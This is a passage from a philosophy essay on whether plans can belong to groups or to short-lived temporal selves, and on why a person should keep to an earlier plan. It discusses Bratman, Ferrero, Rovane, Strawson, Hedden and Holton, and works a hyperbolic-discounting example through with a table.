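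List and Pettit's remedy is for the group to let its earlier judgements constrain its later ones. One way to do this is a "premise-driven" procedure. The owners would vote on the goal and on whether scaffolding was necessary, then accept what followed without a separate vote. They would hire the scaffolding even though two of them had been against it. Under the same procedure, the colleagues in Chicago would take a train that none of them thought they should take.

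A group can also hold a straw poll to see how its members are likely to vote, or reword its questions so that everyone can see how the answers bear on one another. Such measures matter because the owners could become coherent by hiring the scaffolding, but also by deciding not to paint the house once they see the price.

List and Pettit hold that a group that reliably keeps its judgements and aims in order like this has become an agent. Pettit argues that it acts in ways that make sense given its own goals and picture of the world, and that it revises that picture in the light of evidence. As the train example shows, we cannot infer its attitudes from those of its members. List and Pettit regard human beings as natural persons and groups as artificial ones, so the three owners would still be separate agents and would together form a fourth.

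The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether we need to credit the group with a mind. If the procedure works because each member intends to keep the group rational, those intentions may explain everything the group does.

This doubt is not enough to show that the group isn't an agent. Bratman explains how a person governs herself by her attitudes and the way they work together, and nobody concludes from this that the person doesn't exist. But the doubt is a good reason to deny that the owners must become one agent before they can plan coherently. All three could adopt the premise-driven procedure as a shared policy, much as the researcher and her brother share an intention. The group's plans would then be coherent because the three planners were following that policy, whether or not we called the group an agent.

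Bratman has since moved some way towards List and Pettit. In a review of his book *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Roth (2023) explains that Bratman treats an institution as a web of rules, which some members uphold as shared policies and others merely cope with. An institution's decision can function like a person's intention, since it leads people to secure the means to carry it out and keeps them from pursuing conflicting goals. Bratman concludes that institutions can literally have intentions.

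But he doesn't think they need a person's rich set of beliefs and values. Members of rival parties may pass a law for incompatible reasons, and the legislature may then have no reason of its own for passing it. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, another essay on the book, accepts that the theory yields real group-level agents with only a limited range of mental states, but proposes that a morally accountable agent would avoid acting for no reason. Roth wonders whether anything can count as an intention without a richer background. Bratman answers that the background exists, spread among the people who take part. If he is right, something can have and carry out plans without any practical standpoint.

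### Rovane on the boundaries of an agent

The philosopher Carol Rovane agrees with List and Pettit that groups can be agents but rejects their view that human beings are natural persons. On her account, an agent is a set of thoughts and actions held together by a commitment to rational unity, which is a commitment to resolve conflicts among those thoughts, accept what follows from them, and work out what would be best in light of them all. Such a demanding commitment needs a reason, and Rovane finds it in projects that require coordinated thought and effort. An agent extends as far as its unifying project requires, so it may span one human life, parts of several, or only part of one.

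Rovane's main example is her own department's review of its doctoral requirements. Some colleagues wanted two foreign languages, some wanted serious logic, and she wanted to require only a dissertation. If they had simply voted, the director of graduate studies could have told a student only that most of the faculty were in favour, for various reasons. Rovane thinks they needed to share every consideration and work out together what followed from all of them. For instance, if a language requirement was pointless without real proficiency, they had to ask whether a logic requirement was too.

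In such a meeting, Rovane weighs arguments about language examinations that she would dismiss if the decision were hers. She infers that this thinking belongs to the department, even though it happens in her head. The agent who pursues her other projects is then somewhat smaller than a whole human being. Rovane calls this rational fragmentation and doesn't regard it as a failing. A human being can also contain several agents without belonging to any group agent. Her example is a girl who lives in a traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. The girl may deliberate from one point of view at home and from quite another in class.

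A natural objection is that the woman in the meeting is one person doing part of her job, who could get up and leave. Korsgaard's argument about the body supports this. Rovane replies that having one body to move requires much less than rational unity. People with split brains coordinate their movements automatically, without asking whether it is worth the effort, and so do animals that can't deliberate. The woman also doesn't become the one pursuing the department's project by approving of it or helping it along, just as a parent can have good reason to help a child master ballet but no reason to master it herself.

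This reply successfully separates bodily coordination from deliberation, but it is less convincing when two projects need the same body. Suppose the meeting runs late and Rovane has promised to be somewhere else at six. Something has to settle whether she stays. If she weighs the department's needs against her promise, then by Rovane's own test a single point of view includes both, at least for that decision. Rovane could answer that the two agents reach an agreement, as a brother and sister do when they share a car. In that case, a single human being could carry out plans roughly as Bratman's painters do, by agreement between agents who remain distinct.

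Like Korsgaard, Rovane has to say who makes the effort that brings an agent into existence. She answers that human beings are born with the capacity to deliberate, and that a point of view forms as they use it. A child saving up for something has to ask whether today's impulse fits that aim, and so begins to consider today and next month together. Projects that span a whole life, such as a career, come later, if at all. But even to save up, the child must already be able to keep an aim from one day to the next.

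Everyone in these groups can already plan as an individual. Bratman explicitly builds shared intention out of the intentions of people who can already plan. He allows that there could be creatures that plan individually but can't share intentions, and mentions Michael Tomasello's work on great apes, but he describes no group that can plan when its members can't. A's vote in June leads to scaffolding in July only because somebody remembers the decision and still means to act on it. Rovane's colleagues, too, can each decide in the autumn to give a paper in January and then give it. So groups provide good evidence that a plan can belong to several agents at once, but very little about whether a plan could survive without anyone who keeps an intention over time.

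## Can a series of short-lived selves carry out one plan?

Rovane's colleagues can plan together because each of them lasts and can keep an intention from one season to the next. Ferrero instead starts by imagining beings that exist for only a moment and care only about that moment. A moment here is the shortest time in which such a being can do anything, perhaps long enough to peck at a seed. Earlier events affect what it can do, and its action has later effects, but it doesn't care about those effects, so it has no use for a plan. Ferrero then gives these beings a longer life and an interest in the future, one at a time, to see what each contributes to planning.

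### A longer life or a longer view

Giving an agent a longer life, and nothing else, makes it like the foraging pigeon. It can take different kinds of steps, each building on the effects of the last, and natural selection may have favoured the whole sequence because of its benefits. Ferrero thinks it plausible that most or all non-human organisms live this way.

*What good is a diachronic will?* (Ferrero, 2008) clarifies what such an agent lacks by distinguishing activities that merely accumulate from activities whose parts have to fit together. If the pigeon stops early, it has only eaten less, but if a mason stops before placing the keystone, the arch collapses. The mason has to choose each step with the whole arch in mind. Animals sometimes manage complicated sequences without doing this. On one hypothesis, salmon learn a series of smells on their way out to sea and follow it in reverse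 to get home. But they respond only to one smell after another, so they depend on finding the right smell at each point.

Now suppose that the beings can think ahead but still exist only for a moment. A planner can choose among sequences of steps leading to the same result, but it can take only the first step itself. Its plan may still guide others, who might work it out again, receive it from a predecessor, or read a copy someone left. But they may refuse to follow it, or help for reasons the first planner neither expected nor shared. If Monday's planner starts a grant application and Friday's planner submits it only to get it off her desk, the plan succeeds by luck.

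Ferrero concludes that carrying out a plan other than by luck seems to require both foresight and a longer life. He is right that luck is the problem, but avoiding it may not require a longer life. Suppose each momentary planner reliably inherited the aims and plans of the one before, as Lefty and Righty inherited theirs from the man whose brain the surgeons divided. Friday's planner would then submit the application for the reasons Monday's planner had, and could change the plan if the upload page failed. Conversely, a woman who lived through the whole week might wake on Friday with different aims. A longer life helps people plan largely because it lets them keep their aims and plans. Ferrero also argues that even a lasting agent with foresight needs something more.

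### Thinking and acting in the present

Even someone who lives for eighty years can act only in the present, and Ferrero points out that the same is true of thinking. On Monday, the researcher can think about Friday and plan for it, but she can't do Friday's thinking in advance. She also has to wait until Friday to keep her intention that day or give it up.

Ferrero uses "temporal self" for the short-lived centre from which an agent thinks and acts at the present moment. It lasts about as long as what William James called the specious present, the brief stretch that people experience as now, which is several seconds by one estimate. The temporal self moves along as time passes and overlaps with the selves just before and after it, so it isn't a snapshot. It belongs to a lasting agent and can care about what will happen in thirty years, unlike the beings who cared only about their own moment.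 It has more in common with the momentary planners.

A practical standpoint can cover a whole life, but it too can guide the researcher only through what she thinks and does at the time. Ferrero thinks that a reasonably integrated person can't be alienated from her current standpoint, though she may be unsure or ambivalent about it. But she can be alienated from an earlier one. On Friday, the researcher might reread her notes from Monday on why the project matters and find that the enthusiasm in them seems like someone else's, even if nothing dramatic has happened in between. The standpoint she endorsed on Monday is still hers on Friday only if she endorses it again, which she may not do.

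### Two appeals to identity

Suppose a woman has decided to submit an application but no longer wants to. She tries to persuade herself by reasoning that she is the person who decided to submit it, so submitting it is what she stands for. Ferrero thinks that "the person who decided" could mean two things here, and that neither gives her the reason she is looking for.

It could mean that she is continuous with the woman who made the decision. This is true, but people remain continuous through complete changes of outlook, so it doesn't settle whether she should still share Monday's aims. Habit and a half-written draft may make it easier to carry on, but a tendency to carry on doesn't give her what she wants, which is a reason to identify with Monday's standpoint.

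It could also mean that she and Monday's self belong to one integrated agent. For Ferrero, a person has this kind of identity over a period if, throughout that period, she sees herself as a single extended agent and tries to meet some standard of unity over time, whether or not she succeeds. If the researcher had this identity on Friday, it would support going ahead. But she has it on Friday only if Friday's self shares that standpoint, which she is reluctant to do, so appealing to the identity assumes the commitment that is in question.

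The comparison with a choir also suggests a limit to the argument, since a former member may still owe last year's subscription. Ferrero accepts that some practices depend only on continuity. The law could hold Parfit's nobleman to debts he ran up when he was young, however much his politics had changed. If the researcher promised a colleague on Monday that she would apply, she may still owe it to him on Friday to do so. Ferrero also allows that having shared the standpoint until Thursday may give her a reason to keep sharing it. But he argues that no fact about who she already is can rationally compel her to make Monday's aims her own.

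### Sharing a standpoint

Ferrero proposes that a person overcomes this kind of alienation by identifying with her past and future selves. She does so when her present self accepts a single standpoint that covers all of them. In accepting it, she becomes part of one integrated agent, so neither the standpoint nor the agent comes first. Similarly, two people who accept each other's terms have an agreement without doing anything further.

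Ferrero describes a decision about the future as an invitation. When the researcher decides on Monday to submit on Friday, she invites her later selves to continue the project as the same agent. Her Friday self's response determines whether it is a stage of that larger agent or a separate agent, so it is not already separate before it responds.

Hardly anyone experiences planning like this, and Ferrero agrees that the description sounds too intellectual. Identification normally happens by default, because people keep their beliefs and aims from one moment to the next and their surroundings stay much the same. They notice that they have been sustaining this identification only when something threatens it, such as an experience that transforms their values. Ferrero thinks people are not exaggerating when they call this an identity crisis.

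Once her selves share a standpoint, the researcher can reasonably accept a tedious Tuesday for the sake of a grant in October. If Tuesday's self were a separate agent, imposing the tedium on it for someone else's benefit would need a special justification. The shared standpoint is also why her intentions must be stable and her projects must fit together over time. Bratman gave self-governing policies a special role in unifying a standpoint, but Ferrero argued in 2008 that particular intentions and plans contribute equally.

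A shared standpoint need not last a lifetime. Ferrero imagines people who live in stable surroundings, repeat the same activities every day and have no long-term concerns. They might be integrated for only twenty-four hours at a time. If someone asked one of them to save for retirement, she could treat the pensioner she would become as a different agent she might cooperate with.

Standpoints can also overlap. In Ferrero's version of Parfit's story, the nobleman's politics change gradually. In middle age, he still endorses some of his youthful projects and expects to endorse some of his present ones when he is old. His younger self would not have identified with this middle-aged man, and in old age he may share something with his middle-aged self but nothing with the young socialist. Suppose he begins giving away his land at twenty-five, continues on a smaller scale at fifty, and signs the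 last deeds at seventy-five because he now thinks small landowners make a country conservative. If this is still one plan, he has carried it out without ever having a standpoint that covered all of it. Ferrero leaves open how the selves in such a chain should treat one another.

### Bargains between stages

A person's selves might also cooperate while each keeps its own standpoint. Ferrero considers this a real possibility and holds that the selves would then form a "we" but not an "I". Sebo defends a theory of agency on which each agent lasts only a few seconds. He uses "agent" in a purely moral sense, though, and argues that people are still responsible for most, if not all, of their past actions.

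The philosopher Edward McClennen compares the cooperation to a bargain. Suppose that on Monday the researcher expects to lose heart by Friday. She could pay a colleague to sit beside her until she submits, but on both days she would rather keep the money. She can keep it if she will reliably submit on Friday simply because she decided to. McClennen calls this resolute choice. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that she must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, and she can because it saves her money that she values at both times.

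Bratman objects that a bargain requires each party to be able to respond to what the other does. By Friday, Monday's stage is gone, so it can't see whether Friday's stage keeps its side or withdraw anything if it doesn't. The researcher has saved the money whether she submits or not. A defender of McClennen could reply that she would have hired the colleague if she had expected to back out, so only people who keep such bargains get the savings. That is a reason to want to be such a person, but Monday's stage still can't respond to what Friday's stage does, as a bargain requires.

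In *What good is a diachronic will?*, Ferrero raises a different objection. Monday's self and Friday's self ordinarily want the same application to succeed, and for the same reasons, whereas people who bargain start from different aims and each judges the deal by what she gets out of it.

Ferrero adapts an example from William James to show what a bargain between successive selves would leave out. James observed that if twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, none of them is conscious of the whole sentence. Ferrero imagines twelve successive selves who each say one sentence of a twelve-sentence paragraph. The paragraph may be coherent, but only because its author worked on it as a whole beforehand. A lecturer reading from a script can be in the same position as the twelve selves. In a real discussion, she would have to notice how an objection affected what she had already said and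 what she was about to say, and perhaps take something back.

A bargain could get the twelve selves to recite the paragraph, but they could not compose it unless each understood what the others had said and where the argument was going. They would not have to belong to one person to do this. Two colleagues defending a joint paper can answer an objection together, one taking the first half and the other the second, but they need to share an understanding of the argument and a wish to get it right.

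### Acting together with oneself

Bratman thinks a person is one agent over time, not several. But he argues that when she carries out a plan, her intentions at different times are connected in much the same way as those of people who share an intention, so she is metaphorically acting "together" with herself.

Bratman needs the analogy with acting together for cases like that of Sartre's young man. Bratman had argued that the young man governs himself less well over time if he changes his mind, because intentions function to settle what to do and so connect one time with another. But Bratman came to see that someone could describe this function more narrowly. Perhaps intentions are supposed to connect different times only while the agent thinks that the reasons strongly favour the plan, which the young man never thinks. The analogy gave Bratman a further reason to treat these connections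 as part of self-governance.

In his example, someone expects to be short of time at an evening interview, so he decides in advance how to deal with certain questions, working out only some of the details. At the interview, things are as he expected, and he fills in the remaining details and follows his strategy. We can suppose that he made the decision that afternoon, and compare his two intentions with those of the siblings who paint a house.

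The siblings' intentions interlock, and so do his. In the afternoon, he intends to follow the strategy by still intending to follow it in the evening, and does not expect his afternoon intention to control his later actions directly. In the evening, he sees himself as following through on his earlier decision.

The siblings also intend to respond to each other and to make their detailed plans fit together. In the afternoon, the interviewee intends whatever he works out later to fit the details he has already settled. In the evening, he intends to answer in a way that fits those details.

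Each sibling's intention depends on the other's. The afternoon and evening intentions fit this pattern only partly. In the afternoon, he forms his intention because he expects to keep it, and in the evening he may know that he would not have it if he had not formed it earlier. But his afternoon intention depends on what he expects to happen in the evening, not on what actually happens then.

At both times he believes he will follow the strategy if his intention lasts. He can normally tell that all these conditions hold. The siblings can too, because everything is in the open between them.

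The partial match reflects a more general difference in who can influence whom. If the researcher's brother slows down, she can slow down too, and he can respond to that. The interviewee's afternoon decision affects what he does in the evening, but his evening actions can't affect that decision. Bratman replies that some shared activities are like this too. When several generations build a cathedral, influence runs only from earlier builders to later ones.

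The analogy only requires the person to anticipate in the afternoon what he will do in the evening, and then to follow through. Someone might raise Bratman's objection to McClennen here, since the afternoon stage is also gone by the evening, but the analogy doesn't require that stage to respond to anything later.

However, the cathedral shows that this pattern of intentions can't be what makes the interviewee one agent. The builders who laid the foundations and those who finished the towers could have intentions connected in the same way, and they were different people. Bratman can accept this, because he assumes that the interviewee is one agent and uses the analogy to explain how the interviewee's activity is unified over time. The cathedral gives some support to the idea that temporal selves could carry out one plan, since it suggests that a plan can pass in one direction through many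 agents who never meet. But each builder could keep an intention for years before handing over the work, whereas temporal selves would have to hand on theirs every few seconds.

### Strawson's episodic life

Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, argues that some people live well without thinking of themselves as lasting selves. He distinguishes thinking of oneself as a whole human being from thinking of oneself as an inner self. People he calls Diachronic naturally feel that their inner self existed in the more distant past and will exist in the more distant future. People he calls Episodic have little or no such feeling, although they know that they last as human beings.

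Strawson counts himself as relatively Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up towards him, but has no sense that the self now remembering the fall was there. He cares about his future, though not a great deal, and says this concern has a biological basis and doesn't depend on feeling that his present self will be there. He suspects that these differences in temperament are genetic. He thinks people who insist that everyone should live life as a story are generalising from their own case and may needlessly distress those who can't.

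Episodic people can plan to some extent. Strawson mentions making coffee, which involves thinking ahead and doing things in the right order, but he thinks it would be trivial to call this living a narrative. His own work requires more planning. In a note to the reprinted essay, he says that he had classed Joseph Conrad as a Narrative type and that a reader had convincingly questioned this in a letter. In other notes, he leaves some topics for a book he was preparing. If he describes himself correctly, he could correct his earlier work and plan his later work without feeling that one inner self was present throughout.

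Madden claims that to intend to act is to intend that one act oneself. Strawson could accept this and say that the one who will act is the human being, whom he fully expects to still exist then.

*Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson's argument depends mostly on his report of his own experience. It argues that a life like the one he proposes would probably be psychologically fragmented, and that it would lack the capacity for integrity. Fragmentation would make it hard to finish anything that took more than a few days. But Strawson quotes with approval the Earl of Shaftesbury, who was content to "lose self every hour, and be twenty successive selfs" as long as he kept his "opinion", which Strawson takes to mean his overall outlook, character and moral identity. Successive selves with the same outlook could keep promises and complete long projects.

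Shaftesbury's selves would share much of what Ferrero calls a practical standpoint, but they would not care whether they added up to one self. Ferrero holds that an integrated agent must also see herself as extended over time and be committed to her own unity. Shaftesbury could not have carried out long plans if he had also lost his outlook every hour. But if he could carry them out without meeting Ferrero's two further conditions, then long plans need a stable outlook more than they need a conception of oneself as unified.

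### Who issues the invitation?

Ferrero says a temporal self issues the invitation to continue a project, but only as the present stage of the extended agent. So the extended agent seems to exist before anyone has accepted it. In a note, Ferrero compares this to Korsgaard's paradox of self-constitution and admits it is hard to say who issues the invitation and who receives it.

Once the selves of Monday and Tuesday have taken up a project, Wednesday's self can invite Thursday's to join it on behalf of the agent they all belong to. The first invitation in someone's life is puzzling because no later self has accepted anything yet.

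A short-lived self can start a plan for later selves to carry out before they form a unified agent. Similarly, a woman who wants to start a chess club can write to her neighbours in the club's name before the club exists. If some of them join, her letter becomes the first thing the club did; otherwise it remains only her own. The self that starts the plan must be able to think ahead and leave the plan where later selves will find it, which for a human being usually means in memory. A momentary planner could do the thinking, and a body with a working memory could preserve the plan, without either already being an integrated agent.

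But probably no one begins planning with something as deliberate as an invitation. A small child building a tower reaches for the next brick because she remembers the tower and still wants it. She hasn't considered whether to share the standpoint of the child who placed the last brick. Ferrero's idea of identification by default fits her much better. If even this counts as sharing a standpoint, her first plans and her unity over time begin together, but the unity lasts only a few minutes and extends only to the tower.

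## Why keep to a plan or policy that one could now drop?

A child who still wants her tower needs no special reason to place the next brick. A plan's authority comes into question when someone no longer wants to carry it out, or could just as well do something else. If the researcher ought to submit on Friday because she decided to on Monday, this may be because the agent who made the decision is the same one who has to act on it. But some philosophers think rationality concerns only what a person believes and wants now. On their view, she has no more reason to follow her own earlier decision than to follow someone else's.

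### A predictable change of mind

Suppose a publisher owes the researcher a fee for reading a manuscript. She can collect £50 on day 10, or wait and collect £100 on day 13. Like most people, she cares less about a reward the longer she has to wait for it. Let us assume that she follows a formula that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the value she now places on the reward, A is the amount, D is the number of days until she receives it, and k measures her impatience. Let k be 1 per day. On day 0, the £50 is ten days away and its value to her is 50/11, or about 4.5. The £100 is thirteen days away and its value to her is 100/14, or about 7.1, so she plans to wait.

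| Day | Value of £50 on day 10 | Value of £100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 |

Both values rise as the dates approach, but the value of the earlier reward rises faster. They are equal on day 8, and after that she prefers the £50. By day 10 she values it twice as highly as the £100, though only the date has changed. Her preference would never reverse if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion. If that proportion were a tenth, the £100 would always be worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, times as much to her as the £50, because it always comes three days later.

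A naive chooser does not foresee the reversal. On day 0 she plans to wait, and on day 10 she takes the £50. A sophisticated chooser predicts the switch. If she can't prevent it, she plans from the start on having only £50. If she can prevent it, she may pay to do so. On day 0, any sum above about £64 on day 13 is worth more to her than £50 on day 10, so she would give up as much as about £36 of the £100 to make the publisher hold the money until day 13. By day 7 she would give up at most £12.50, and after day 8 she would no longer want the arrangement. A resolute chooser, in McClennen's sense, decides on day 0 to wait and then waits, without paying anyone to make her.

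The resolute chooser ends up with the most money, but on day 10 she takes an option she values at 25 over one she values at 50. It is hard to see why a decision she made ten days earlier should justify this.

One answer is that she is a single agent over the whole fortnight and should count what she gains over all of it. *Diachronic Structural Rationality* (Ferrero, 2014) considers an argument of this kind for keeping one's intentions stable. Someone who sees herself as one agent with one life can count costs and benefits over that life, and may revise what she currently cares about to gain more. But Ferrero also asks why the unit should be a whole life rather than a shorter part of it. Waiting leaves the researcher better off over any period that includes day 13, so she doesn't need lifelong unity. She does need, on day 10, to care more about day 13 than her discounting allows.

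### Changing sides without misjudging anything

Sartre's young man has no such reversal of preference. Since he never thinks he can rank his mother's claim on him against that of the Free French, he can decide to stay with her and then decide to fight without misjudging either option. Bratman calls this "shuffling". In a 2012 essay, he proposed that it is irrational to drop an intention while still confident that one has adequate grounds for it, even if one's grounds for something else are just as good.

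Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, rejects this demand as too conservative. Deciding to stay usually changes the situation. The young man tells his mother, finds work nearby and turns down a place on a boat, and he may then have better reason to stay than to go. But if his reasons still don't settle the choice, Ferrero thinks the young man would commit the sunk-cost fallacy by staying merely because of what he has already put into the plan. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, add that shuffling need not divide the young man's point of view, since the same values guide him when he decides to stay and when he decides to fight.

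They are probably right about a single change of mind, but repeated changes are harder to defend. As Bratman points out, if two options are incomparable, a further consideration in favour of one may leave them incomparable. Suppose that each change of plan costs the young man a week's wages. Losing that money can't settle the choice between his mother and his country now, just as it couldn't have at the outset, so he can change his mind again and lose another week's wages. After ten changes he has been little help to his mother and has never reached the Free French, though he had adequate grounds for every decision.

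Ferrero accepts that a habit of shuffling wastes time and effort, and that this waste can justify a general policy against shuffling, but he denies that it makes each change of mind irrational. If the young man adopted such a policy, he could still ask on each occasion why not make an exception. Bratman wants a reason to keep to the plan that applies on the occasion itself.

### Self-governance as an end

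His later answer, in the 2018 collection, starts from a case of temptation. A man decides in the morning to drink only one glass at a party that evening. He knows that once there he will think it better to drink more, and that he would regret it afterwards if he did. If he keeps to one glass, he acts against his judgement at the time and so seems not to be governing himself. If he drinks more, he breaks the connection between his plan and his action. Either way, he seems unable to govern himself over time, although people usually regard willpower as a good example of self-governance.

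Bratman thinks that the man's standpoint at the party must contain something besides his earlier decision and his present judgement. He proposes an end, meaning something the man cares about for its own sake. He concludes that this end is self-governance over time, rather than steadfastness or making earlier sacrifices worthwhile. Steadfastness seems to be little more than a taste for tidiness, and a man who made up his mind only that morning may have sacrificed nothing.

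This end can change what a person's present standpoint favours. Bratman does not assign it a number, but suppose that on day 10 the researcher cares about governing herself over the fortnight as much as she cares about £30 in hand. Waiting is then worth 55 to her and collecting the fee is worth 50, so she can wait without acting against her present standpoint. If the end were worth only 10 to her, she would still favour collecting the fee. Bratman accepts that the end will sometimes be too weak, and holds that it supports keeping to a plan only if her whole standpoint, including this end, would favour doing so.

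The end supports waiting as an instance of self-governance, and waiting is an instance of self-governance partly because of the end. This may look circular, but a wish can help bring about the thing wished for. For example, a woman's wish to play a game wholeheartedly may make her play it wholeheartedly.

The end helps less in the case of Sartre's young man. It gives him a reason to stay once he has decided to, but as Bratman acknowledges, the two options may remain incomparable even then. So the end explains what he loses by shuffling between them, but does not show that he must not shuffle.

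It may also justify too much, as a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following noon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will reach her bank in the morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks. At noon she has nothing to gain by drinking, but if she cares about governing herself over time, she might seem to have a reason to drink it anyway.

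Bratman tries to avoid this result by arguing that a plan can extend to a time when the person looks back on how she carried it out. The man at the party would be glad to have kept to one glass, whereas the woman would regret having drunk the toxin for nothing. Drinking it would connect her with the self who made the plan but not with the self who looks back.

However, expected regret doesn't always count against a plan. Hinchman imagines a man who is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. He intends to spend a loving week with them first and expects to regret that week for the rest of his life. Hinchman points out that this expectation doesn't stop him from forming the intention or give him any reason to drop it. Some regrets don't count against a plan because the person who has them no longer understands what made it worthwhile.

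Even if Bratman can deal with these cases, people may not have the end he describes, and Millgram doubts that it matters much to them. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that many people long to be swept away by passion or by events. People have children, who disrupt their plans, and take jobs in which an employer can disrupt them at will. They use mobile phones to rearrange their day almost minute by minute. Millgram suspects that they care much more about convenience.

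Some of this evidence is weak. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram himself distinguishes fantasies from desires. Most people who enjoy watching someone run along a crane in a Bond film, he notes, would refuse to try it. Readers of thrillers may be just as reluctant to live like the characters. And people who choose to bring up a child take on about twenty years of planning, so their choice is poor evidence that they don't care how their lives fit together.

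Millgram's case of the battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders is more serious. Suppose the commander intends to cross a river and believes he needs boats, but sends for none. He has made the same mistake as a researcher who knows she needs a signature and does nothing to get it, and Millgram thinks both mistakes should have the same explanation. But the commander may not care about governing himself, and in this campaign he is not supposed to.

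Millgram suggests a reading of Bratman's argument that does not depend on what anyone cares about. On this reading, unless the commander's intentions about the river are coherent, he has no definite position on crossing it. This explains his mistake and the researcher's equally well. But it supports coherence at one moment much better than it supports keeping to a plan, because the researcher's position is clear even if she takes the £50 on day 10.

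### Is rationality only about the present?

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden defends the view that, as far as rationality is concerned, a person's relation to herself at another time is not importantly different from her relation to someone else. Lenman's review of the book, *Reasons without Humans*, identifies two central claims. The first is that all requirements of rationality concern how a person is at a single time. The second is that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden would therefore not look for a mistake in what the researcher does on day 10 by comparing it with what she decided on day 0. On his view, she should treat her earlier decision to wait as she would treat the same decision by a colleague in her position, as advice that may be good but doesn't bind her.

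Hedden is partly moved by puzzle cases about personal identity, and fission shows why such cases might matter. Lefty, one of the two people who result from a fission operation, wakes up with a plan to write a paper. It would be strange if we couldn't say whether it is rational for him to keep to the plan until philosophers had settled whether he was the person who made it.

His view also offers an explanation of the young man's losses. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions instead of ordinary actions. He uses this against arguments that someone's preferences or beliefs are irrational, when those arguments are based on how a rational person would behave over time. Each time the young man changes sides, he makes a reasonable decision. The changes are bad for him as a series, but he never decided on the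 series. Two strangers can likewise make reasonable decisions that together leave them both worse off, and we would not call either irrational. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to question whether rationality requires people's choices at different times to be consistent.

To refute Hedden, someone would need to find a requirement that a person can violate over time while being perfectly rational at every moment, which is how *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a fundamental requirement over time. The young man is not a clear example, since many people see nothing irrational in his change of mind. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes a better one, the requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. The researcher is not at fault at any given moment on Tuesday for not yet having worked out how to draw up her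 budget, but she would be at fault if she never did.

Hedden could reply that at some point she will believe she has to settle the details now or fail, and that if she still doesn't settle them, she is incoherent at that moment. This seems right when there is a clear deadline. It is less clear that it covers reasoning itself, which takes time and can go badly even if she is never incoherent at any one moment, for example if she keeps starting on the budget and drifting off. Podgorski (2016) argues more generally that rational requirements can apply to mental processes that extend over time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

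If Hedden is right, a plan can still have some force when the time comes to act, because the person who made it usually remembers it. Ferrero compares a remembered intention to a summary of the thinking that led to it. On Friday, the researcher believes that she remembers Monday's decision correctly and that it is still justified, and she has little time to reconsider it. It would then be irrational for her to drop it, unless she had found an alternative that seemed equally well supported. She has all of these attitudes on Friday, so the requirement concerns Friday alone. If she had completely forgotten the decision, she would not violate the requirement by doing something else. According to Altner's *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (2021), John Broome similarly holds that intentions get their power to settle matters over time from rational pressures at single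 moments.

This account doesn't obviously require that the same person made the plan. Ferrero suggests that a mathematician could in principle adopt another's conclusions as directly as she adopts her own from memory, and that rejecting them arbitrarily would be just as irrational. He is more cautious about intentions, because someone who let another person's intentions guide her would risk losing her autonomy, and she could rely on them only if they suited what she cared about. But he thinks the same is partly true of her own past intentions, because what she cares about can change while she remains the same person.

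On Ferrero's approach, the researcher should ask on day 10 whether she is in a better position to decide than she was on day 0. She has learned nothing new, and the only difference is that the money is close. If she regards her impatience as a distortion, she should trust the earlier decision, but if she thinks £50 today really is better than £100 in three days, that decision no longer seems justified to her. Ferrero leaves open whether further requirements could help with strong temptation.

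Nefsky and Tenenbaum object to treating one's past self as an adviser. In their example, someone looks at a menu at breakfast, decides to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and orders it at noon. By then he probably knows better what he would enjoy, and reconsidering would take no effort, so saving effort doesn't justify keeping to the plan. He is carrying out a decision he made himself rather than obeying his past self.

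This explains why following a plan need not threaten anyone's freedom. It doesn't show that someone who decided to have a burrito must have it even if he no longer wants one, and Nefsky and Tenenbaum don't claim that it does. They rely only on the same agent persisting over time, which makes the decision his own but leaves him free to drop it.

### Leaving the question closed

Richard Holton defends resolutions, and thinks the resolute person should avoid reconsidering hers on day 10. As Hinchman explains in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Holton holds that it can be rational to have a disposition not to reconsider, and rational to carry out an intention because of that disposition, even if one would have changed one's mind by reconsidering. David Gauthier had gone further, arguing that a person should sometimes keep to a plan even after reconsidering it. On Holton's view, the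 researcher decides on day 0 to wait and then gets on with her work. She prefers the £50 from day 8 onwards in the sense that she would choose it if she compared the two rewards, but she doesn't compare them.

This requires very little unity over time, because she only has to remember that the matter is settled and be able to leave it alone. Bratman agrees that this is often sensible but thinks it can't be all there is to willpower, because people who face temptation often reconsider. If the researcher passes the publisher's office on day 10, she may start comparing the rewards even if she doesn't mean to.

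Hinchman uses the toxin case to raise a different objection. Holton accepts that nobody could form the intention to drink the toxin if the offer came only once. But he thinks that if such offers were common, it would be rational for people to train themselves and their children not to reconsider, and that they could then form the intention and collect the money. Hinchman replies that anyone who drank the toxin would still feel like an idiot afterwards, because she already had the money and could have spared herself the illness. Holton can say that she would never have received the money without the disposition not to reconsider. That is a good reason for her to be glad she has the disposition, but it doesn't give her a reason to drink.

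On Hinchman's account, forming an intention is like telling a story to one's later self. The self who must act is a character in the story, and the self who later looks back is its audience. On day 0, the researcher pictures herself after day 13, looking back on how she trusted her decision when the £50 was within reach. She can intend to wait only if she does not picture herself asking, "What on earth was I thinking?" That question is about her trust in the decision, so if the publisher went bankrupt on day 12 and she lost the whole fee, she still need not regret having trusted her decision to wait.

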